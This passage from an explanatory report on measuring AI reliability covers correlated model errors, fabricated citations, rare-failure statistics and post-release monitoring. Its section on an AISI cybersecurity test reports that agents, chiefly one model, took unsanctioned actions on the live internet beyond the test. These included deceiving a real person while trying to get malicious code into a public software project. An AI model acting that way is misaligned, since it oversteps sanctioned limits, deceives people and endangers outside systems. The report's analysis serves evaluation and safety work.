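Restoring a checkpoint does not undo what the agent has done to the outside world. It can recover an earlier draft of an invoice, but not money the agent has sent. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that a restored agent may even make the same payment twice. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request a key and rejecting duplicates, but an agent writes its request anew, so the second one may differ enough to be accepted. Their own sample gives no evidence on how often this happens, because in 92 of the 95 runs no agent changed a shared or outside system. Payments, deletions and messages to customers have to be checked before the agent acts, because they may be impossible to undo.

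## How errors spread across people, records and models

An error in one task can cause damage well beyond that task. Many systems may share its cause, someone may copy it into a record that others rely on, or developers may train a later system on it. In each of these ways, errors that look minor individually can add up to a large loss.

### One cause, many errors

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together because they share a cause. If a software update makes a model misread dates, for example, every invoice it processes that day is more likely to be wrong. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of errors for a given average error rate, but it makes the actual number much harder to predict.

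Let s² be the variance of one case, which is p(1 − p) when the chance of an error is p. The variance of a total is the sum of the n separate variances plus a term for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cases. Each pair contributes r·s², where r is the correlation between two cases. The variance of the total is therefore

n·s²·[1 + (n − 1)·r]

With 10,000 cases and a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is 100. If the errors are independent, the correlation r between errors in any two cases is zero, and the standard deviation is about 10 errors. If r is only 0.01 for every pair, the variance is about 101 times as large, and the standard deviation rises to about 100.

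A correlation of 0.01 means that two cases are both wrong about once in 5,000 pairs instead of once in 10,000, which nobody would notice by looking at individual cases. It can arise when the error rate is about 0.8% in 19 batches out of 20 and 5.3% in the other one. With 10,000 cases per batch, most batches then contain about 77 errors, but the bad batch contains about 530. An operator who has seen only good batches will slightly underestimate the average error rate and won't know about the bad batch.

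When errors are correlated, increasing the number of cases does little to make the error count more predictable. In a million cases with a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is 10,000. The standard deviation is about 100 if the errors are independent, but about 10,000 if the correlation between them is 0.01.

The formula uses one average correlation, but real errors usually come in clusters. Errors in two cases that trigger the same fault may be almost perfectly correlated, while errors in two other cases may be uncorrelated. Robodebt's income averaging was close to perfect correlation because it repeated one fault in every file it matched.

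### Different models, similar mistakes

Using models from several companies should make errors less correlated, but perhaps by less than a buyer would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

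Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they had different developers and designs. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the start-up Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed.

Comparing models' agreement with chance overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both were wrong, which is above the chance rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that both answered correctly appear to share an error.

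Shared errors make a second opinion less useful, whether they come from a tempting wrong answer or a flaw in shared training data. Suppose two models both miss the same 10 questions out of 100, and a firm accepts any answer on which they agree. At the 60% rate of agreement on wrong answers, six wrong answers get through, compared with about three if the models chose their wrong answers at random. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

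These models date from early 2025 or earlier. If greater accuracy does make models' errors more alike, the mistakes of current models may overlap even more, though these models also make fewer mistakes on questions of this kind.

### Rejection by every employer

Correlated errors are worst for people who depend on getting a different answer elsewhere. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for when the same people receive a negative outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the observed share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. For example, if three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants and their errors are independent, all three will reject the same 0.1%. If all three actually reject the same 2%, the measure is 20.

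In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Systems' failures overlapped more when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of the shared model than when they adjusted the whole model. Knowing that two systems use the same supplier's model is therefore not enough to predict how similar their failures will be.

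Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring, using 60 real résumés and 20 language models. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none, roughly the rate expected if five or six firms chose independently at random. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have had no interview.

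Some of that 20% may have been unsuited to the job, since the figure does not separate mistaken rejections from justified ones. Human managers also tend to reject the same people, partly because they share prejudices. But the degree of prejudice varies between firms. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant treated unfairly by one firm had a reasonable chance of fairer treatment at another. That chance shrinks if both firms use the same screening software.

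The results look better for applicants when firms compete for them. In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants, so half the applicants went without a job whatever method the firms used. Those hired got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it ranked highest had several offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications rather than one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. This smaller advantage helps people who have little time to apply, but it also means that sending more applications does little for anyone the model ranks low. The simulation covers one round of hiring. If firms kept the same model for years, its mistakes would probably keep the same people from being hired again and again.

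Employers can lose as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even though the algorithm is more accurate for each firm on its own. A firm with its own ranking may find a strong candidate whom the first firm overlooked, but a firm with the same ranking will overlook them too. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms did worst when they shared one language model. They did best with the newest model from each company, even though these models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, so accuracy mattered more than variety in that simulation.

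### Why insurers fear simultaneous claims

Insurers rely on failures happening separately, so correlated losses worry them more than a single large one. According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a thousand losses caused at once by a fault in a widely used model. He called this a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

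Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the worst year in a hundred costs about $124 million. If they follow the pattern of good and bad batches described above, with a correlation of 0.01, one year in 20 costs about $530 million. If a single fault triggers every policy, the insurer owes $10 billion. A policy limit can cap the size of each claim, but it doesn't limit how many policies one fault can trigger.

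The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that one flawed model could cause losses in many sectors and jurisdictions at once, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. Insurers usually protect themselves against hurricanes and local recessions by spreading their business across countries and industries, but this may not protect them against AI failures.

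Insurers have started to change their policies. WR Berkley proposed to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI, according to The Decoder. AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its own proposed exclusions immediately but wanted to have the option. In 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which supplies standard forms to much of the US industry, introduced an optional exclusion to general liability policies for losses arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

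Correlation is only one reason insurers exclude AI risks. Insurers also complain that AI systems are opaque and their losses hard to model, according to the law firm Fenwick. Exclusions are also profitable, since they reduce what insurers pay out and create demand for separate AI cover. The best evidence that correlation itself matters is what insurers still cover. Munich Re insures losses from the errors of some AI screening tools, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Chubb covers some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents, in which one model's failure affects many clients at once, according to the Marketing AI Institute. A company whose supplier fails may therefore be covered only if few others have the same problem.

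### From a model's answer to a court ruling

An error can also spread after the system that made it has stopped running. Fabricated citations, which refer to sources that do not exist, are the easiest of these errors to trace.

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and a judge fined them $5,000. The judge caught those citations in time, but other false citations have made it into rulings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a public database of such cases, records two examples from the spring of 2026. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as sources of fabricated or misrepresented case law. Once a false authority appears in a real ruling, even a careful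 lawyer can pass it on by quoting that ruling.

Charlotin's database had 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

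The number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026). Charlotin's total would keep rising anyway because he adds decisions and never removes any, so a rising total does not mean that the problem is still growing. Fewer new cases could mean that lawyers check their citations more carefully, or that judges have stopped writing about every fake one. The database cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

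Deleting a fake citation can leave the error in place. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill AI describes, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The court held that this did not correct the filing. A reader of the shortened version would have had even less reason to doubt the claims.

### Fabricated references in science

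Scientific papers show how many fabricated references get past the people who could stop them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers against large databases of publications. Some genuine references fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the share of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and treated any later excess as hallucinated.

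Papers in four collections contained an estimated total of about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August the rate ranged from 0.21% of references in a collection of biology preprints to 1.91% in a social science collection. Most affected papers had only a few false references among many real ones, so each paper looks sound, and a few careless authors cannot be responsible for most of the problem.

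Existing checks stopped only a minority of hallucinated references. Moderators at arXiv, a large preprint server, rejected papers containing them at a higher rate than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references still got through. The researchers also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

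A separate audit in The Lancet identified 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of tools for finding such citations, reports that the proportion of affected papers in the audit rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Language models may not have invented all of these citations, since fraudulent paper mills also fabricate references.

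Both audits found an increase in hallucinated references, and that increase is much better established than either audit's total. One audit's figure is one paper in 458, or about 0.2%, while Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. A statistical excess can include real references that are hard to find, and an audit that counts only identified fabrications will miss many.

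In some fields, hallucinated references are still uncommon. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, confirmed 30 in 14 papers and calls them "relatively rare in absolute terms". But at the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

How far a fabricated reference spreads depends on how often people copy it. Suppose each paper containing one leads an average of c later papers to repeat it. If c is below 1, one error ends up in an average of 1/(1 − c) papers, including the first, which is two papers when c is 0.5 and ten when c is 0.9. If c is 1 or more, the expected number keeps growing. Nobody appears to have measured c, but in most fields it is probably well below 1, because few references of any kind are copied that often.

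Copying also makes the error harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar, a search engine for research, that matched no real publication and existed only because other papers had cited them. Someone who looks up the reference will find an entry and may take it as proof that the paper exists. The audit would also have missed a fabrication that had spread far enough, because it accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title.

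Most of these references do little damage beyond wasting a reader's time, and software can find them by looking them up. A real source cited for a claim it does not support is harder to catch, because someone has to read the source. Zhao and colleagues believe such errors are more common than invented titles, though they did not count them.

### Decisions that shape their own data

A system that learns from its past decisions can produce data that seem to confirm an early mistake. Suppose a benefits agency can audit 10,000 claims a year, and 2% of claims are fraudulent in each of two districts. Because of an old rumour, it audits 6,000 claims in the first district and 4,000 in the second. It finds 120 frauds in the first and 80 in the second, which seems to support the rumour. If the agency then divides each year's audits in proportion to the frauds it found the year before, the split stays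 at 60 to 40 indefinitely, even though both districts have the same fraud rate.

The gap grows if the agency responds more strongly to the number of frauds found in each district. If it divides audits in proportion to the square of that number, the first district's share rises to 69% the next year, then 84%, then 96%. By then the agency has almost no data from the second district that could correct the mistake.

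The agency could break this loop by dividing the number of frauds found in each district by the number of audits there, which gives 2% in both. Other loops are harder to break because the data needed to correct them doesn't exist. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approves the loan. If its model wrongly rejects seasonal workers, none of them can show that they would have repaid, and the next model's training data contains no evidence of the mistake. To find out, the bank would have to approve some seasonal workers at random and accept the losses.

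The data can also include false outcomes. For example, when people pay a false debt instead of appealing, it counts as a recovery. A model trained to predict recoveries would select more people like them, and its measured performance would improve as it did so.

Some evidence suggests that such loops can happen with real records. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied a predictive-policing algorithm to drug arrests in Oakland, California. It repeatedly targeted neighbourhoods where police had already recorded many offences, although survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how police would have acted on the predictions. An agency can correct these errors if it also receives data that don't depend on its own decisions, such as results from random audits or reports from the public.

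### Training on model output

Zhao and colleagues warn that future language models may learn hallucinated references from the open-access papers that contain them. They did not test this, but earlier experiments have tested the effects of models learning from one another's output.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. Quality declined from one generation to the next, a process they called model collapse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

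When each new model learns from text that the previous model wrote, rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions an unusual disease, and each model learns from 10,000 sentences. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no mention of the disease (0.9999^10,000), in which case no later model can recover it. The chance that the disease has disappeared rises to about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Average quality may still look good because common material survives, but anyone who asks about the disease will get a poor answer.

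This result depends heavily on discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually add new data to what they already have. In their experiments, models of text, images and molecules collapsed when new data replaced the old at each generation, but not when synthetic data was added to the original data. In linear regression, a simple mathematical case, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial level if the data accumulate. If the data accumulated in the disease example, the original sentence would stay in the training data permanently.

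Their reply suggests that a general collapse is unlikely as long as developers keep their older data. Keeping that data offers less protection against fabricated references, because these remain in the training data alongside the original papers and a model can learn from both. Developers can filter out titles that match no publication, provided the databases they check do not also list the fabricated ones.

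## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Fabricated references are common enough that their rate can be estimated by counting them. System B's failure has a one in ten million chance per output and does not happen in most years, so its operator has to estimate the rate without having seen a case. A record with no failures still gives some information about the rate, and a short calculation shows how much.

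### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A system with failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)^n of completing all n trials without a failure, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. When p is 3/n, that probability is about e^(−3), or 0.05, so a system with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time.

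300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. A claim of "below one in a million" needs about three million clean trials. After one clean year, B's operator can claim only that B's failure rate is below three in a million. That limit is 30 times the true rate, and at that limit the expected loss would be $3 million a year. Showing that the rate is no higher than its true value of one in ten million would take 30 clean years. A single failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the operator would need 47 years in total.

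Multiplying the bound on the failure rate by the number of queries gives a bound on the expected number of failures. If a chatbot passes all 1,000 tests and then answers a million queries a day, the test results are consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day.

Even these modest claims depend on the trials being independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and words each one ten ways, the 300 trials may contain little more information than 30, and the bound would then be 10%. The grader also has to recognise every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Strictly, the count of trials restarts whenever the developer changes the system.

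The rule uses only the test record as evidence. An engineer who knows that a refund agent has no access to the payroll system can be sure that it won't pay anyone's salary twice, even if it has passed few tests. That confidence is only as reliable as the engineer's knowledge of how the system works.

### What driving records can settle

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

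Measuring the fatality rate takes much longer than setting an upper limit on it. A count of k random events typically varies by about √k, so an estimate to within 20%, at 95% confidence, needs about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 400 years to cover that distance, GlobalSpec reports. Fortune reported in 2016 that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

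Ten years later, the driverless-taxi company Waymo has almost reached the smaller distance. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five US metropolitan areas that its published figures cover. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from its published percentages and differences, and the last row applies the national death rate from 2016.

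| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Crash in which an airbag deployed | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Deaths | about 3 | not reported separately | unknown |

Chance cannot explain the first three reductions. Even for serious crashes, where Waymo's count is only three, the 95% interval is about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 85% to 99%.

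Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatalities. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate for human drivers. One fatal crash would raise it to about 1.7. The national rate is also a rough comparison, because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's figures cover surface streets in cities.

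Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and lists all three as a 100% reduction, but the evidence is much stronger in some of these cities than in others. In Los Angeles, with 67.1 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.04 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Austin the bound is 0.14, only just below the human rate of 0.17. In Atlanta, with 8.6 million miles, the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet with the human crash rate would have had about a 15% chance of no serious crashes there.

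An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the general finding. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. In Austin, where the study had little data, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Both studies cover only the conditions in which the cars have driven. Analysts caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo also pools the miles driven by every software version it has used, since dividing them by version would leave too few for each. The record is therefore an average over many versions, so a dangerous fault in the latest one would hardly change it at first.

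Almost all of this evidence came from carrying passengers after release. Kalra and Paddock's main point still stands, because a developer cannot show a low death rate by test driving before it carries its first customer.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A developer can test a language model much faster than a car can drive, but the model may answer billions of queries a day, and testing on that scale before release is impractical. However, the same query can produce a different output each time, so a developer can estimate its probability of producing a failure, even if that probability is small, rather than only recording a pass or a fail.

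In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict failures that have not yet occurred by first estimating, for each test query, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to ask the same query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. Another, which takes less computation, is to calculate the probability of one particular harmful output from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token.

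They then look only at the riskiest queries, because most of the danger often comes from these. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the upper tail should follow a regular pattern. To find it, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it:

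log(share of queries at or above the score) = a × score + b

The researchers extend the line to find the score that only one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should reach, then convert that score back to a probability.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in queries. A straight line in the scores means that it will keep shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 (a probability of about 0.2%) and 1.8 for one in 100,000 (about 1.7%). A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 to fail about once in 60 attempts, although the riskiest query tested fails only about once in 10,000.

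Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability and found that it can be high even when no single query is likely to fail.

The method was tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast results for simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

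The average error, though, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The method fits a line to only ten points, so the result is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Errors were much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a more realistic experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. The probabilities in that experiment were larger, which probably made them easier to predict.

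The method has been checked only for deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion spans six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but nobody can confirm this without running the billion queries. The models they used also date from 2024.

A more fundamental limit is that the method assumes deployed queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. If users ask about new subjects, or attackers change their approach after each refusal, the line describes the wrong set of queries. Developers can reduce the problem by testing on queries from earlier use, but those don't include uses that only a more capable model makes possible.

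### Making rare outputs common

Asking a query again and again is expensive when failures are rare, and calculating the probability of one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* offers a cheaper estimate based on importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The researchers make an altered copy of the model in which harmful outputs are more common, sample from the copy, and then correct for the alteration:

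estimated probability = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over k sampled outputs

Here p(x) is the probability that the original model produces the output x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered copy does. h(x) is 1 if an AI judge classifies the output as harmful and 0 if not. An output that the copy is 2,000 times as likely as the original to produce has a weight of 1/2,000.

Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 attempts and the copy fails once in five. In 500 samples, the copy produces about 100 failures. If each has a weight of 1/2,000, the estimated failure rate of the original model is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 attempts from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

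The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every output the original can. Its precision depends on how closely the copy's failures resemble the original's. If the copy seldom produces the original's typical failures, the few it does produce get very large weights, and most estimates will be too low because most samples contain none of these failures. The researchers therefore choose, from many possible copies, the one they expect to give the least variable estimates.

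They tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small models with public weights. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 samples closely matched direct counts from 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The comparison with direct sampling validates the estimates only down to probabilities of roughly one in 10,000. If the true probability is one in 10,000, 10,000 direct samples have a 37% chance of containing no failure, and the comparison left out queries for which direct sampling found none. One published estimate, five in a trillion, may be correct, but checking it by direct sampling would be impractical.

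In direct counts, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. Given 10,000 attempts at each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe in a single-answer test can differ when each request is repeated many times.

Errors by the judge could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless output in 10,000 would make 63% of safe queries appear to fail at least once. The judge's false alarm rate was probably lower, since Olmo-3-7B appeared to fail on only 17.9% of queries in the same test. But estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate requires a judge with even fewer false alarms, or a person to check every flagged output.

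The researchers also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive. Rewording one request to Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in seven million to one in 700. A developer who tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the reworded request by a factor of 10,000. The assumption that deployed queries resemble test queries therefore looks unreliable, even without attackers.

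Testing many wordings of a request helps estimate rare failures. In one study, estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. The researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting how a model will respond to a new kind of request is harder.

Outsiders cannot apply the method to most commercial models because it requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason step by step before answering. The researchers describe how to extend the calculation to longer conversations, which would need a realistic simulation of the user, but they have not tested this extension.

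### Unsanctioned actions in a test of agents

Tests of agents usually involve far fewer trials, because one run can take many hours and a person may have to read the record afterwards. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran seven models on two simulated computer networks to measure how well they could solve cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). That is 8.2% of the runs, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14%.

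The rates differ greatly between models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models, and the remaining figures follow by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

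The overall 8% therefore depends on how many runs each model had. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, the overall rate would have been about 21%. The other five models' lack of failures is weak evidence that any one of them is safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent deceived a real person while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, although it reports that some other actions had limited effects outside the test. It also says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

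The intervals in the table assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. Some agents left material online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one connected line of activity. Because of this correlation, the true uncertainty is wider than the calculated intervals.

The conditions differed greatly from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The task was difficult, and in some runs a faulty set-up led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

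Converting 21% into a deployment rate requires knowing how often deployed agents face similar conditions. If one task in 100,000 involved such conditions, and Mythos 5 behaved the same way, they would lead to unsanctioned actions in about two tasks per million. Importance sampling makes a similar correction using weights that researchers can calculate for every output, but nobody can calculate the weight of an unusual test environment. The result also excludes failures under conditions AISI did not create, so the total could be higher.

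The choice of denominator also biases the estimate, because these 122 runs were studied after a security alert drew attention to them. AISI had run many other evaluations and is now auditing past ones for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. If the audit finds little, the rate across all its tests will be well below 8%. Still, the incident shows that the behaviour is possible and that it was not especially rare in at least one current model under these conditions.

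### Deliberate search and random sampling

A tester can sample queries at random from ordinary use or search deliberately for queries that cause failures. Random sampling gives an estimate of how often failures occur in ordinary use, but it will probably miss rare ones. With 1,000 random queries, the chance of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure is about 1%. Deliberate search is far more likely to find that failure, and the developer can then fix it. But a tester who finds ten failures in a week of searching has learned very little about how often users will encounter them.

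Jones and colleagues point out that a search can mislead by finding a failure that depends on an input no user would ever type, or by missing a common failure because the tester looked in the wrong place or stopped too early. A search that finds nothing therefore can't bound the failure rate as the rule of three does. The 3/n bound requires random trials, and a search is useful because it concentrates on inputs more likely to cause failures instead of sampling at random.

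Waymo has not driven enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes directly, so it has used a kind of deliberate search to study them. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but they cannot reveal a kind that only a driverless car would cause, because records of human crashes would not include it.

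The two approaches work better together. Once a search has found a risky type of query, the developer can count how common that type is in ordinary use and then test it heavily. Suppose 1% of queries are of the risky type, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them. A test of 10,000 random queries would include only about 100 risky ones and would have about a 90% chance of showing no failure. If the developer instead tests 10,000 risky queries, it should see about ten failures. Multiplying that failure rate of one in 1,000 by the 1% share gives an overall rate of one in 100,000.

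That figure covers only the type of query that the search found. For the other 99%, the developer must still rely on the rule of three. If it tests 10,000 of those queries and sees no failures, the upper bound on their contribution is about three in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate it has just measured. More tests of the risky type will not lower that bound, so the developer would need many more tests of ordinary queries without a failure, or a good reason to believe the model cannot fail on them in the same way.

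## Statistical monitoring of errors that build up slowly

A test before release measures a system only as it is at that time. After release, suppliers update their models, users ask about new subjects and rules change, and an error rate of 2% can become 3% without anyone noticing. If an agent handles 20,000 refund requests a week, that rise adds 200 wrong decisions a week, or more than 10,000 a year. None of them looks unusual on its own, so the operator can find the change only by counting errors over time.

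### What uptime and complaints miss

Most software teams watch uptime, the share of time a service is available, and latency, the time it takes to reply. These measures reveal crashes and overloads, but they don't change when an AI agent refunds $80 instead of $18, because a wrong answer takes as long to produce as a right one and arrives in the same format. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this kind of measurement operational monitoring and distinguishes it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended.

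Complaints, like appeals, miss most errors that people do not notice or that favour them. Suppose one wrong refund in 200 leads to a complaint. At a 2% error rate, the company makes 400 errors a week and receives an average of two complaints. If the error rate doubles, it receives an average of four. But even at the 2% rate, it will receive four or more in about one week in seven, so the doubling looks like normal weekly variation.

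Asking users for feedback does not fix this. One participant in NIST's workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

### From logs to an estimate

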